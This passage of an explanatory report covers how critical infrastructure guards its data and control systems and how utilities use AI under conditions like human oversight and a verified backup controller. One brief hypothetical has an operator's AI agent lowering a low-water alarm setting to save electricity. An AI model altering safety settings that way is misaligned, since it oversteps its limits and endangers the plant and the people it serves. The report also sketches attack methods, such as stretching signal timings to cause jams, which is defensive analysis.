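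Filings in California also suggest that the trade continues. In March 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, identified 33 brokers that had told the state they sold or shared data with buyers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in 2025. These filings don't prove that anyone broke the rule, which permits small volumes and many kinds of deal. Under a separate 2024 law, brokers that did not collect identifiable sensitive data themselves may not sell any amount of it to those four countries.

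### Action against sellers of location data

In the United States, several authorities restrict the sale of location data, each covering part of the market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats selling precise location data without informed consent as an unfair business practice. In May 2026 it announced a proposed settlement with Kochava, a firm it accused of selling location data from hundreds of millions of mobile devices.

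Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) sets out the terms of the order, which would bind Kochava and one subsidiary for ten years. They could not sell or disclose data about sensitive locations, except to provide a service that a consumer had directly requested from them and expressly agreed to. They would also have to check that their suppliers had obtained consent. Customers who already hold Kochava's historical location data would receive a notice, which illustrates how little anyone can do once data has been sold.

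The order focuses on places that reveal something private, so it would probably not cover a phone's daily trip across a bridge. The Yale Journal on Regulation also criticises the order for not banning Kochava's own use of sensitive data.

Some states go further and ban sales even with consent. *Privacy on the Map (Part 2)* (Alajaji, 2026) lists Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia as states with new limits. Virginia's ban took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers data that places a person within a radius of 1,750 feet (about 530 metres), according to The Record's *Virginia enacts ban on precise geolocation data*. It applies only to sales for money and does not cover aggregated or less precise data (Proskauer, *Virginia Expands VCDPA with Ban on Sale of Precise Consumer Geolocation Data*, 2026). A company that trades location data for a service may therefore be exempt.

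Oregon's ban, in force since January 2026, uses the same radius and exempts some communications and utility purposes, according to Proskauer. MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans Sale Of Precise Location Data* (2026) reports that New Jersey's law applies to operators of websites and online services. Maryland has one of the strictest laws, but privacy advocates allege that brokers are breaking it by selling to police and immigration agencies, according to Joffe-Block's *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (2026).

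The 530-metre radius in Virginia's definition protects a person's home address better than it protects a city's traffic pattern. If a broker rounded each position to the nearest one-kilometre square, the data would probably fall outside the definition, because the corners of such a square are about 700 metres from its centre. The data would still show which districts people leave at eight in the morning.

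Federal law also generally forbids phone companies to disclose a customer's location without consent, with exceptions for emergencies. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the largest carriers a total of nearly $200 million for sharing access to such data. AT&T and Verizon challenged the FCC's process for imposing fines, and the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC on 4 June 2026. The companies need not pay right away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026). If they refuse to pay, the government must offer them a jury trial before it can collect, according to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026).

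### Protected plans of the network

Privacy law largely does not cover technical details such as a substation's wiring, so governments protect such information separately. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can designate detailed engineering or vulnerability information as critical energy infrastructure information, which bars officials from releasing it under freedom-of-information laws. Researchers and others with a legitimate need can apply for access and must usually sign a non-disclosure agreement. The protection does not cover information that only gives a facility's general location.

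Another American scheme protects what companies voluntarily tell the government about weaknesses in their systems. Officials may not release this information to the public or use it to regulate the company, and an official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year. Without these protections, a utility might not report its weaknesses. The scheme does not restrict anyone who obtains the same facts independently.

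The EU's Open Data Directive, which lets people reuse much of what public bodies hold, excludes sensitive information about protecting critical infrastructure.

These schemes mostly bind officials and the people who receive documents from them. They do little to stop an engineer from uploading a network diagram to an outside AI service. CISA and its partners advise utilities against sharing sensitive data with AI models that other companies host, but there is no penalty for ignoring this advice.

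### Holding data more safely

An organisation that holds this data can also limit what a thief or careless buyer would learn from it, most surely by collecting less. A roadside camera can count vehicles without storing number plates, and a utility that bills monthly does not need a meter reading every minute.

Aggregation replaces individual records with totals, such as the number of vehicles on a road in an hour. Small totals still reveal individuals' movements. If only one car leaves a village at five every morning, a count of one shows its driver's routine. Data holders therefore often withhold counts below a minimum.

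Totals can also reveal details about small groups when someone compares several of them. Suppose a city lets outside planners query its traffic database. A user asks how many vehicles crossed a bridge before six, then asks again with one street's residents left out. The difference is the number of vehicles from that street. Limits on overlapping queries can prevent this, and logs help the city notice when someone tries it.

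In a secure analysis environment, researchers work on the data holder's computers and take away only results that staff have checked. CISA and its partners recommend a similar approach for AI in a plant, with the control network pushing readings out to the AI system so that the system needs no permanent connection into the network. Utilities should also log access to the data and use their contracts to control whether a vendor may train models on it. An AI agent with permission to read every file would bypass most of these controls.

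### Hiding one driver among 2,000

Differential privacy adds random noise to published statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. If two datasets are identical except that one includes a particular driver, the probability of the city publishing any given result from one must be at most e^ε times the probability of publishing it from the other. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including the driver can make any result at most about 10.5 percent more likely.

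For a vehicle count, the city can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off in both directions. The scale of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one driver can change the count. Each driver counts once, so Δ is 1 and the scale is 1/0.1 = 10. The average size of the error is 10 vehicles, and 95 percent of errors are smaller than 30.

If 2,000 vehicles crossed a bridge, the city might add random noise to the count and publish 1,991 or 2,013. An average error of half a percent makes no difference to a planner, but nobody can tell from the figure whether a particular driver crossed. If only four vehicles crossed at night, the same noise would, on average, be larger than the count itself.

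The guarantee weakens with every release. If the city answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and usually get within three vehicles of the truth. The city must therefore set a total privacy budget and divide it among everything it publishes. To keep ε at 0.1 for a driver who might appear in all 24 hourly counts of a day, it must add 24 times as much noise to each count.

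| What the noise has to hide, at ε = 0.1 | Noise scale | Average error in a count of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One driver in one count | 10 | 0.5 percent |
| One driver in 24 hourly counts | 240 | 12 percent |
| A group of 500 drivers in one count | 5,000 | 250 percent |

The last row shows why differential privacy cannot provide the protection infrastructure needs. An attacker who wants to jam the bridge cares about 500 drivers at a time, not any particular one. If the bridge can carry 2,100 vehicles an hour, a published count of about 2,000 shows that it is nearly full. Noise strong enough to hide this would also make the count useless to the city's planners, who also need to know how full the bridge is.

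### What an attacker can learn without private data

Public maps already reveal a good deal. The Chicago simulation needed only a street map to place its false reports. Raman and colleagues built their model of London's grid from OpenStreetMap, a free map maintained by volunteers. They assumed that power lines follow the roads, and they connected each building to one of nine substations, usually the nearest.

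Secrecy had some effect here, because an attacker could not use such a model to find out which real line is closest to its limit. But the simulated attack didn't need that information. It went to randomly chosen people across the city, and the power cuts were scattered rather than concentrated in a few districts. Keeping the plans secret does more against someone who wants to operate a particular circuit breaker.

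AI also weakens the barrier because a model can learn from movement records without anyone pooling them. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Data Silos*, trained a model this way to predict where people will go next. Each data holder trains the model on its own city's records, then passes it to the next. To keep the model from forgetting earlier cities, an older copy generates artificial trips in those cities for it to train on. In tests on six city datasets, the model performed about as well as one trained on all the records together.

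Yuan and colleagues have published the code and models, so a user can benefit from the patterns in the data without seeing the data itself. A city that guards its raw records but releases a model trained on them has disclosed some of what it meant to protect. Yet the paper is also evidence that restrictions work, because they describe individual traces as scarce for privacy and legal reasons, and models of individual movement as less developed than models of overall flows, for which data is easier to get.

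### The case for open data

The people who run and study infrastructure need the information too. Transport planners use traffic counts to decide where to add a bus lane. Builders need to know where gas pipes and cables lie before they dig. Yuan and colleagues complain that the data behind most published mobility studies is kept private, which makes it hard for other researchers to compare methods or check results.

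Open data also helps defenders find weaknesses. The London researchers used a free map to show that spare capacity in local lines makes a false discount far less dangerous. If only the utility could have built such a model, the public would have had to trust its view of the risk. Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment, because residents who cannot see where its network is overloaded will struggle to argue that the company should spend more on it. Even the evidence about brokers selling data to foreign buyers came from filings that California requires.

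Supporters of data limits can accept most of this and still favor withholding the material most useful to an attacker. Planners can work with last month's hourly traffic totals without knowing any named driver's route. The public does not need a waterworks' control logic or the current pressure in its pipes. Researchers who need detailed records can use them in a secure environment.

Withholding individual records would also make the behavioural route less efficient. An attacker with household data could send a false discount offer only to owners of electric cars. Without that data, the attacker would have to message a large part of the city, including journalists and the utility's own staff, which would make a public warning before the evening peak more likely.

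Operators cannot do without live readings, but a utility can keep them off public websites and give each supplier only the readings for the equipment it maintains. This would make it harder for an intruder to judge whether a command had worked, though the intruder could still send one if a pump's controller accepted commands from outside.

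## The case for keeping control systems out of reach

Industrial safety engineers focus first on securing equipment, such as a pump's controller, rather than on limiting what an attacker knows. A leaked wiring diagram matters much less if no outsider can send the controller a command and a bad command can't make the equipment hurt anyone. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate have built much of their recent advice around this idea.

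The argument rests on physical limits, which hold however capable the attacker is. A better AI model may find more flaws in a firewall's software or try more passwords per minute, but it can't send a signal through a cable that doesn't exist. Physical limits also work when nobody notices the attack, which matters because control networks often keep few logs. The intruders in Ukraine went undetected for about six months.

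### Taking controllers off the internet

The cheapest safeguard is to make controllers unreachable from the public internet. In July 2026, attackers targeted American water utilities that had left programmable logic controllers (PLCs) exposed. According to CISA, they changed passwords to lock operators out and disconnected the devices by altering their network addresses. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026), citing CISA's figures, reports that attackers targeted more than 100 exposed systems that month.

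*Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that by October the attacks had reached hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Many of the affected devices had default passwords or none, and should never have been online. Disconnecting the devices from the internet would have stopped these attackers without anyone having to detect them. The intruders in Ukraine came in through the office network, so this measure would not have stopped them.

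### Zones and one-way gateways

Segmentation limits how far an intruder can get after breaking into the office network. A waterworks might put its billing computers in one zone, the PLCs that run its pumps in a second and any safety equipment in a third, with a firewall at each boundary that passes only the traffic the plant needs. Someone who steals a billing clerk's password would still have to get through a firewall to reach the pumps.

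Shared logins can undo this separation. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and three government departments, advises operators to keep office and plant login systems separate. It also describes much smaller zones, down to separate read and write permissions for individual values inside a PLC. With such permissions, a pump supplier could read the tank level but not change the set point.

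A firewall is software, and people misconfigure it. A one-way gateway, or data diode, enforces the direction of traffic in hardware. In a common design, the plant's side has a light transmitter and the outside has only a receiver, so readings can leave but commands can't enter. An attacker who takes over the outside computers can't use the gateway to send commands in, because it has no equipment for transmitting in that direction.

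A diode blocks the replies that most network protocols need after each message, so the gateway needs extra software to simulate them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) warns that a badly deployed diode can harm operations by dropping these two-way exchanges. A diode also blocks the operator's own remote commands, so it suits a treatment plant with staff on site better than an unstaffed pump house 40 kilometres away.

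### The traffic-signal cabinet

Even if an attacker gets past all these defenses and can send commands to a controller, a separate safety device can still provide some protection, as it does in traffic signals.

In the United States, a metal cabinet near a junction with traffic lights holds the controller that sets how long each light stays green. The cabinet also holds a conflict monitor, which measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps. A card in the monitor specifies which green lights may be on together, such as those for opposite directions on the same road. In the traditional design, these settings are wire links on the card, so nobody can change them over a network.

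If an intruder turns the lights green for the main road and the side street at the same time, the monitor detects a forbidden combination. Within about half a second, a relay switches the lamps from the controller to a simple flasher. Drivers from every direction see flashing red, which means the same as a stop sign, until a technician comes to reset the cabinet. The monitor responds only to voltage, so it works equally well against an intruder, a programming mistake or a short circuit.

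The conflict monitor in a traffic signal prevents collisions but not congestion. Cars leave a queue at a green light at about one per lane every two seconds. If the signals repeat every 90 seconds and give the main road 45 seconds of green, each lane passes about 900 cars an hour. An intruder who cuts the green to 15 seconds reduces that to 300 without triggering the monitor, because no two greens conflict. If 800 cars an hour arrive in each lane, the queue in each lane grows by 500 cars in an hour, which is more than three kilometres of traffic.

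Flashing red also slows traffic at a busy junction, so an intruder who only wanted a traffic jam might not mind setting off the monitor. Other safety systems have the same limitation because they protect people and equipment by stopping the process, which at a waterworks means that no water is delivered.

Attackers have also attacked safety systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) lists the Triton malware, which targeted the systems protecting human life at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Such attacks are the strongest reason to keep safety equipment off the ordinary control network. If an intruder reaches that equipment, CISA and its partners suggest that shutting down the plant can limit the harm to financial losses.

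### Limits built into the machinery

Mechanical and electrical limits are simpler still because they contain no software to attack. At the waterworks described earlier, someone who changed two numbers in the PLC's memory could make the pump run dry. An engineer could prevent this by wiring a float switch into the pump's power supply. When the water in the first tank falls too low, the float drops and cuts the power, even if the PLC is signalling the pump to run.

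Other limits work the same way. An overflow pipe drains excess water before a tank bursts, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure exceeds the strength of the spring. A slow-closing valve prevents the pressure surge that can crack a pipe when moving water stops suddenly. A chemical pump may be too small to deliver a dangerous dose.

These devices also protect against an operator's own AI. An agent that lowers the setting of a low-water alarm to save electricity can't move the float switch. However, the devices protect only against dangers that an engineer foresaw, and they need maintenance, because a relief valve can rust shut. Fitting them to an old plant may also require a temporary shutdown.

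### Running by hand

If an attacker makes a controller useless, operators need another way to keep the service going, as several Minnesota towns did in July 2026.

Public works staff in Braham were alerted by trouble at the well that fills the town's water tower. They cut off the equipment involved, reloaded it from a backup and had the plant running again within 90 minutes, according to ASIS's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. Nobody lost water, because the tower normally stores about two days' supply. Officials in Plymouth found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, which pump sewage to higher ground. They disconnected the devices from the cellular network and switched to manual operation.

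Other utilities lost pressure or had flooding. Low pressure can allow untreated groundwater to seep into pipes, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. The damage depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, the type of PLC, and whether the device controlled equipment or only monitored it. Officials reported no evidence that the attacks had made drinking water unsafe, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*.

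Braham's tower helped the town as much as its backup did, because it gave staff up to two days to solve a problem that took 90 minutes. Electricity networks rarely have such a reserve, so running a network "by hand" mostly means relying on the automatic controls at each power station while staff coordinate by telephone.

### Zero trust for old machines

Zero trust means checking every request, even those from inside the network, on the assumption that an intruder has already got in. The US guidance of April 2026 adapts this approach to operational technology (OT), and CISA and its partners say that simply copying the office version would be "neither reasonable nor feasible".

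Many old devices can't check who sends a command, so the agencies strongly recommend doing the checks on a jump host, a single well-protected computer through which all remote users must pass. At the waterworks, a technician who wants to adjust the pump from home would first log in to the jump host with a password and a second proof of identity. The jump host could record the session and end access after an hour.

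Safety also affects how these safeguards are designed. Operators need emergency accounts that work when the normal checks fail, because a forgotten password must not prevent someone from stopping a pump. The agencies also generally prioritize digital signatures over encryption, because an unencrypted message remains readable if a certificate expires and the plant can keep running. Digital signatures show who sent a message and that nobody altered it.

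Plants are easier to monitor than offices in one respect, because they do much the same thing every day. Engineers can define the range of normal commands and set the network to raise an alarm at anything else. A command to switch off the main controller would stand out more than an odd email would in an office.

In the guidance, CISA and its partners warn buyers against equipment whose security depends only on an air gap, meaning it has no network connection. Staff still carry files in on USB sticks, and contractors still plug in laptops. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is the best-known example, and investigators widely believe it crossed an air gap on a USB stick.

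But zero trust depends on software making correct decisions, and a more capable attacker might defeat that software. It makes sense to add zero trust to diodes and float switches, but replacing them with it would give up the main advantage of the engineers' approach, which is protection that doesn't depend on software decisions.

### What CI Fortify asks operators to do

CI Fortify, a programme Australia started in October 2025, prepares operators to cut their control systems off in a crisis and keep working. The Australian Signals Directorate wants operators to be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild those systems completely if necessary.

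CISA launched an American version in May 2026. It asks operators to plan for a crisis in which they can't rely on telecommunications, internet access, vendors or service providers, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. They should be able to operate like this "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports.

On 28 July 2026, two days before the warnings about water utilities, the American and Australian agencies and their partners published a joint guide to isolating vital systems (announced in CISA, 2026). Under the guide, an operator first identifies the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. It then works out how many megawatts or litres a day its most important customers need, such as military sites. Next it groups its systems by importance and exposure, maps every connection to the vital ones, builds points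 where staff can cut those connections, and tests the plan.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the last step with a fictional electricity transmission company, which would disconnect in stages as the threat grows:

1. Block access to the control systems by staff working from home.
2. Block remote access from the company's own offices.
3. Cut all links between the control systems and other networks.
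4. Cut the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

Disconnecting systems in stages lets the company respond early to a warning, when it would hesitate to disconnect everything. The company should decide in advance what will trigger each stage, so that managers don't have to argue about it during an attack.

Isolation often fails because of dependencies that nobody noticed. A control network may take its time signal from the internet, or share a login server or storage with the office. Cutting the link can then stop the plant the operator was trying to protect. The agencies therefore recommend periodically isolating all the vital systems together, because testing one system alone can miss its dependence on the others. They also advise keeping a paper copy of the plan. Crowell's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations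 for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* adds that recovery may depend on an outside licensing server that the operator can no longer reach.

The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, the largest American pipeline for refined fuel, shows how depending on office systems can disrupt fuel supply. The intruders breached the company's office systems, and it shut down 8,850 kilometres of pipeline as a precaution. The US East Coast had fuel shortages for a week, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. A company that had already practised running its pipeline without its office network might have kept some fuel moving.

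Operators need to be able to rebuild their systems in case they isolate them too late. An intruder may already have planted malicious code that activates after the systems are disconnected, or may have tampered with the normal backups. Operators need tested, offline copies of their software and settings, and spare equipment near the sites that would need it.

Isolation also creates risks. Cut-off systems miss security updates, outside experts can't see what is happening in them, and staff move more files on USB sticks. The machines that scan those sticks may also be out of date. Plants therefore have good reason to practise full isolation for emergencies and rely on segmentation, data diodes and safety devices the rest of the time.

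### More than 100,000 devices still online

Engineers have given this advice for years, but a lot of equipment is still reachable from the internet. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted about 134,000 hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024 (*2026 State of the Internet*, 2026). Umbelino counted around 180,000 exposed internet addresses a month during 2025, using a different set of protocols, and found the total roughly flat (*2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, 2026).

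Both figures include equipment other than exposed PLCs at power stations and waterworks, and Umbelino's includes heating and lighting controls in ordinary buildings. No public count shows how many of these devices could interrupt an essential service. Still, more than 40,000 of the hosts that Censys found are in the United States, and the attacks of July 2026 involved only a small fraction of that number.

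Finding the owners is harder than finding the devices. About 70 percent of the hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where public records often name the telephone company rather than the utility. A researcher who spots an exposed PLC at a pump house may have no one to warn except the mobile carrier, which doesn't control the device. In July, CISA advised even well-run utilities to check for cellular modems that suppliers or contractors had installed.

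Some owners don't know which devices they have. Greig reports that a government watchdog found only 7 of 22 US civilian agencies had fully met a requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices two years after the deadline. Geller (2026) reports in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* that hacking campaigns and published vulnerabilities have barely reduced the amount of important infrastructure exposed online.

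Engineers reply that these numbers show how few operators have followed the advice, and that it still works for those who have. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that specialises in OT, argues in *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) that AI strengthens the case for keeping control systems out of reach. In an alert on 30 November, CISA said that new AI attack tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. A plant that needs weeks to schedule an outage can't respond by installing updates faster, as an office can, but it can take a device off the internet. Ampyx Cyber also argues that the year's evidence, including a warning about Siemens controllers, points more to reachable devices than to unpatched ones.

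Exposure appears to have fallen in Europe. Its share of the hosts that Censys found dropped from 36.5 percent in 2024 to 32 percent in early 2026. Applied to the world totals, those shares imply that Europe had about 4,000 fewer exposed hosts, while the number elsewhere rose by roughly a tenth. New European security rules may have contributed, but Censys says its data can't establish the cause.

### Why operators keep connecting

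Operators connect equipment because it saves them money and time. A supplier who can log in to a faulty pump at midnight may fix it in ten minutes instead of driving two hours to reach it. Manufacturers also build connectivity into their equipment. Umbelino describes modern controllers that have their own web servers and can send data directly to cloud services. Since industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years, a utility that buys such a controller today may have to protect it into the 2050s.

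The engineers usually answer that reading data should be kept separate from sending commands. An AI service that predicts pump failures needs only the readings, and a diode can deliver those. This matches the advice on AI that CISA and its partners gave in December 2025. The separation doesn't work for an AI system that adjusts the set points itself from the cloud, because that system has to send commands in. The utility would have to run the model on computers inside the control zone, or have an operator enter its recommendations by hand. Both options are slower and more expensive, and the engineers' position will probably come under the most pressure here.

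Suppliers' remote access is harder for a grid company to control when the equipment belongs to its customers. A solar inverter converts the current from solar panels into the form the grid uses, and its manufacturer can often update it or switch it off over the internet. A grid company can segment its own network, but that doesn't protect the inverters on its customers' roofs. If a manufacturer, or someone who had broken into its servers, switched off enough inverters at the same time, the grid would lose a large amount of generation. Governments worry about this most when the manufacturer is based in a rival state.

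For equipment that an operator owns, CISA and its partners advise giving outside companies access only with authorisation and supervision. Many operators open a supplier's connection only for an agreed maintenance period. The agencies also mention using approved product lists and choosing products by where they are designed, made or assembled. These measures can keep a distrusted supplier out of a power station, but they depend on the owner having a purchasing department, so they offer little help with household solar panels.

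Manual operation is another weak point. An operator who has watched a screen for ten years may never have opened the valves by hand, and a utility that automated its pumping stations to save on staff may not have enough people to run them manually. Plymouth had 16 affected sites. Running that many by hand is hard work for a few days and would exhaust a small team over three months.

Engineers answer that isolation leaves most of the automation running. If a PLC is sound, it can keep filling a tank using its own sensors after staff cut the outside link, and staff have to take over only the tasks that relied on that link. They need full manual operation only when controllers have failed or can no longer be trusted. According to Crowell, CISA wants operators to practice switching to manual operation in drills. Drills require overtime and put the service at some risk, so they are easy to postpone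 in a year without an attack.

### When the users cause the overload

Isolating control systems does nothing to stop attacks that disrupt infrastructure by changing how people behave. A city could put a data diode on every traffic-signal cabinet and still have a traffic jam if thousands of drivers believed a false accident report.

Physical margins help because they work whatever caused the overload. The relays that protect a grid from hijacked appliances would respond the same way if households were tricked into overloading it. Spare capacity in local lines, the most effective protection in the London simulation, would also help. But thicker cables and larger transformers are expensive, and a utility would have to pay for them from the same budget as its firewalls and drills.

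## The case for using AI in operations under strict conditions

AI appeals to utilities largely because it could help them get more out of the cables they already have. A better demand forecast lets a grid company keep less power in reserve, and a model that detects an odd vibration in a pump can prevent an emergency repair. People who make this case expect AI to spread through control rooms regardless of what anyone advises. They would rather decide what it may control, and what runs the plant when it fails, than debate whether to allow it.

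### Where AI advises

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that machine learning can make forecasts more accurate and give control-room staff recommendations fast enough to use in a critical moment.

In July 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of a language-model tool to help check maintenance outage requests, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Companies submit these requests before they take a power line or generator out of service, and an error in one can mislead the studies that the control room relies on. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who work for the operator, wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that the tool's suggestions would remain advisory and that people would keep the final decision.

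Khuhro writes in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (2026) that the tool has since gone into production. The California operator oversees reliability for much of the western United States and receives more than 700 new requests a day, which take about 40 hours of staff time to review. Each night the tool goes through more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and reviewers see the results when they start work. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built the tool, gives figures for its speed but none for the errors it misses.

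Other tools sort alarms. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, has built one that picks out the critical alarms and answers plain-English questions about them. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a similar tool, from a US national laboratory, that runs on the control room's own computers.

### Where AI acts

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, lets AI activate the grid's reserve power, known as control energy. At first, the software advised control-room staff. Steiner reports in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* that they were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took up so much of their time. The company brought in interns to help increase its use. Between January and May 2025, Swissgrid turned the software into an autopilot that estimates how much control energy the grid will need, chooses the cheapest offers and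 activates them. Staff watch the grid as a whole and regularly check the results.

Steiner works for Swissgrid and reports no savings or failures, so the account provides little evidence of how well the autopilot performs. It does suggest that the software may not stay "advisory only". Staff have the least time to read advice on hectic days, when they need it most, so the temptation to let the software act is constant.

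South Korea has gone furthest in using AI to treat water. K-water, the national water company, completed a pilot of autonomous operation at a plant in Hwaseong in April 2022, according to its *AI Water Treatment Plant*. AI runs the major treatment processes there, including the inlet valves, according to AWWA, the American waterworks association, whose leaders visited the plant. The city of Daejeon planned to put AI fully in charge of dosing coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together, at one of its plants from May 2025, and The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System* reported the launch. Busan started its own project in April 2026, according to Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026).

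Speed is a large part of AI's appeal in operations. Shin (2025) estimates that an operator who sets the dose from laboratory tests and experience takes more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water.

In 2012, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed a traffic-signal system called Surtrac at nine junctions in Pittsburgh, where it automatically adjusted green times as cars arrived. Google's Green Light, presented in 2023, only recommends new signal timings, and city engineers decide whether to use them. With either system, the conflict monitor in the signal cabinet still blocks two conflicting greens. Supporters of AI in operations want roughly this arrangement everywhere, in which software is free to optimise but a simple device stops it from doing anything dangerous.

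### Would operators accept a ban?

*Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) describes boards, executives and investors pushing AI into industrial plants. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for such plants. Some operators are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. The pressure leaves less time for testing and leads companies to vet new suppliers less closely. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* contrasts this with the usual pattern for essential services, which planned, bought and tested technology before gradually introducing it.

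AI also comes built into other products. CISA and its partners warn that some industrial devices now include it and may need an internet connection to work. A water utility that banned AI could still acquire it when replacing a controller.

The argument that operators will use AI anyway is weak by itself. Operators also connected their controllers to the internet against years of advice, which led to the wave of attacks in July 2026. The argument works only if operators would follow conditions more readily than a ban. That seems likely for conditions that let them keep most of the savings, and much less likely for conditions that cost money every month with no visible benefit.

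### Four principles for operators

CISA, Australia's cyber agency and partners from five other countries published the fullest list of conditions on 3 December 2025, in guidance with four principles. The guidance is voluntary, though the EU's AI Act will make some similar conditions legal duties.

The agencies first want operators to understand AI, including how it fails. Staff should be able to check a model's output by other means, such as a separate vibration sensor or looking and listening themselves, and should know what to do if the output is wrong. They should also keep practising the manual skills they would need without the model. The operator, the manufacturer and any contractor have to agree in advance who is responsible for what.

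Under the second principle, an operator considers whether AI suits the job or an established technology would do. The agencies give the example of a company that wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails. Before buying anything, the company sets targets, including 25 percent less downtime and 15 percent lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare. If the product misses those targets, the company has a reason to drop it.

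This principle also covers data and suppliers. An operator should know where its training data is stored, who can change it and which country's laws apply to the company holding it. Suppliers should list the software in their products, disclose where any AI model runs and tell customers if they discover that the AI can give improper advice. The agencies also want the operator to be able to switch AI features off, and suggest asking whether the product can run on site without a constant link to the supplier. A small utility may struggle to get these terms from a large manufacturer, but it can still ask for them before signing a contract.

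The third principle covers governance and testing. Tests should begin on equipment built for testing, move to realistic systems with real controllers attached, and only then continue in a working plant. Operators should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to its non-AI controls. CISA and its partners concede that current international AI standards are mostly designed for office systems, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires. An operator can therefore follow all this advice and still lack certification.

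The fourth principle covers oversight and fallback. People remain responsible for physical safety, whatever tools they use. Where AI changes the control logic itself, the agencies want points where a person has to step in, though how well people do this is disputed. Logs should record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that an investigator can tell them from a technician's. The emergency plan should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

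Operators should also compare a model's false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a utility has 1,000 pumps, of which 10 will fail next month. A model catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the 990 healthy pumps, or about 50. The crew then receives about 59 warnings, most of them false. After a few months, the crew may stop opening up pumps that the model flags.

### Language models and safety decisions

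CISA and its partners advise against letting large language models make safety decisions, partly because the models can invent plausible answers. The models' reasoning is also hard to audit, and engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

Language models have improved a great deal in the year since. If they invented fewer answers, that would weaken one of the agencies' reasons, and a supplier can reduce the randomness in their output. The difficulty of auditing them is harder to fix. After an accident, an inspector needs to establish why a chemical pump stopped, and a model's explanation of its output may not match what caused it. The agencies say it is an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial use.

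The advice leaves room for models that only inform people, as in California, but informing can be hard to separate from deciding. If a storm sets off 400 alarms in ten minutes and a model ranks a vital one 200th, nobody will read that alarm in time. In practice, the model has made a safety decision, even though a person is nominally in charge. A control room could avoid this by keeping safety alarms on a separate list that the model can't reorder.

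Khuhro reports that grid specialists discussing this sort of missed event recommended comparing the AI's results with those of older methods and testing the AI separately for each task and region. They also relied on staff to catch what the AI missed, which helps only if staff see the evidence it overlooked.

### A simple controller in reserve

Many of the agencies' conditions depend on someone noticing that the AI has gone wrong. Runtime assurance works even if nobody notices. An unverified AI controller proposes each action, and a monitor compares the state of the process with a limit. Before the process can cross that limit, a simple, verified controller takes over. Computer scientists developed a version called the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, and aviation engineers have since adopted it.

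The proof has to cover only the monitor and the backup, not the AI, which may have millions of parameters. The monitor and backup can be as short as the pump program on the waterworks testbed. CISA and its partners recommend part of this approach when they ask for thresholds and a return to ordinary automation, but they leave each operator to work out where to set its thresholds.

Take a tank whose level must stay below 95 percent. An AI system controls the inlet valve and tries to fill the tank when electricity is cheap. The tank fills at 2 percent a minute, the valve takes 3 minutes to close, and the level sensor may be wrong by 1 percentage point. While the valve closes, the level can rise by 2 × 3 = 6 points, and it may already be 1 point higher than the sensor shows. The backup therefore has to take over when the reading reaches

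95 − 6 − 1 = 88 percent.

At that moment the true level is at most 89 percent, and three minutes later it is at most 95. These figures assume that water flows at the full rate until the valve shuts, but the flow falls as the valve closes, so the level will usually peak lower. An engineer would still set the takeover point slightly below 88, because 88 leaves no margin in the worst case. If the monitor reads the sensor only once a minute, the level could also rise by up to 2 points before the monitor detects it, which would lower the takeover point to 86.

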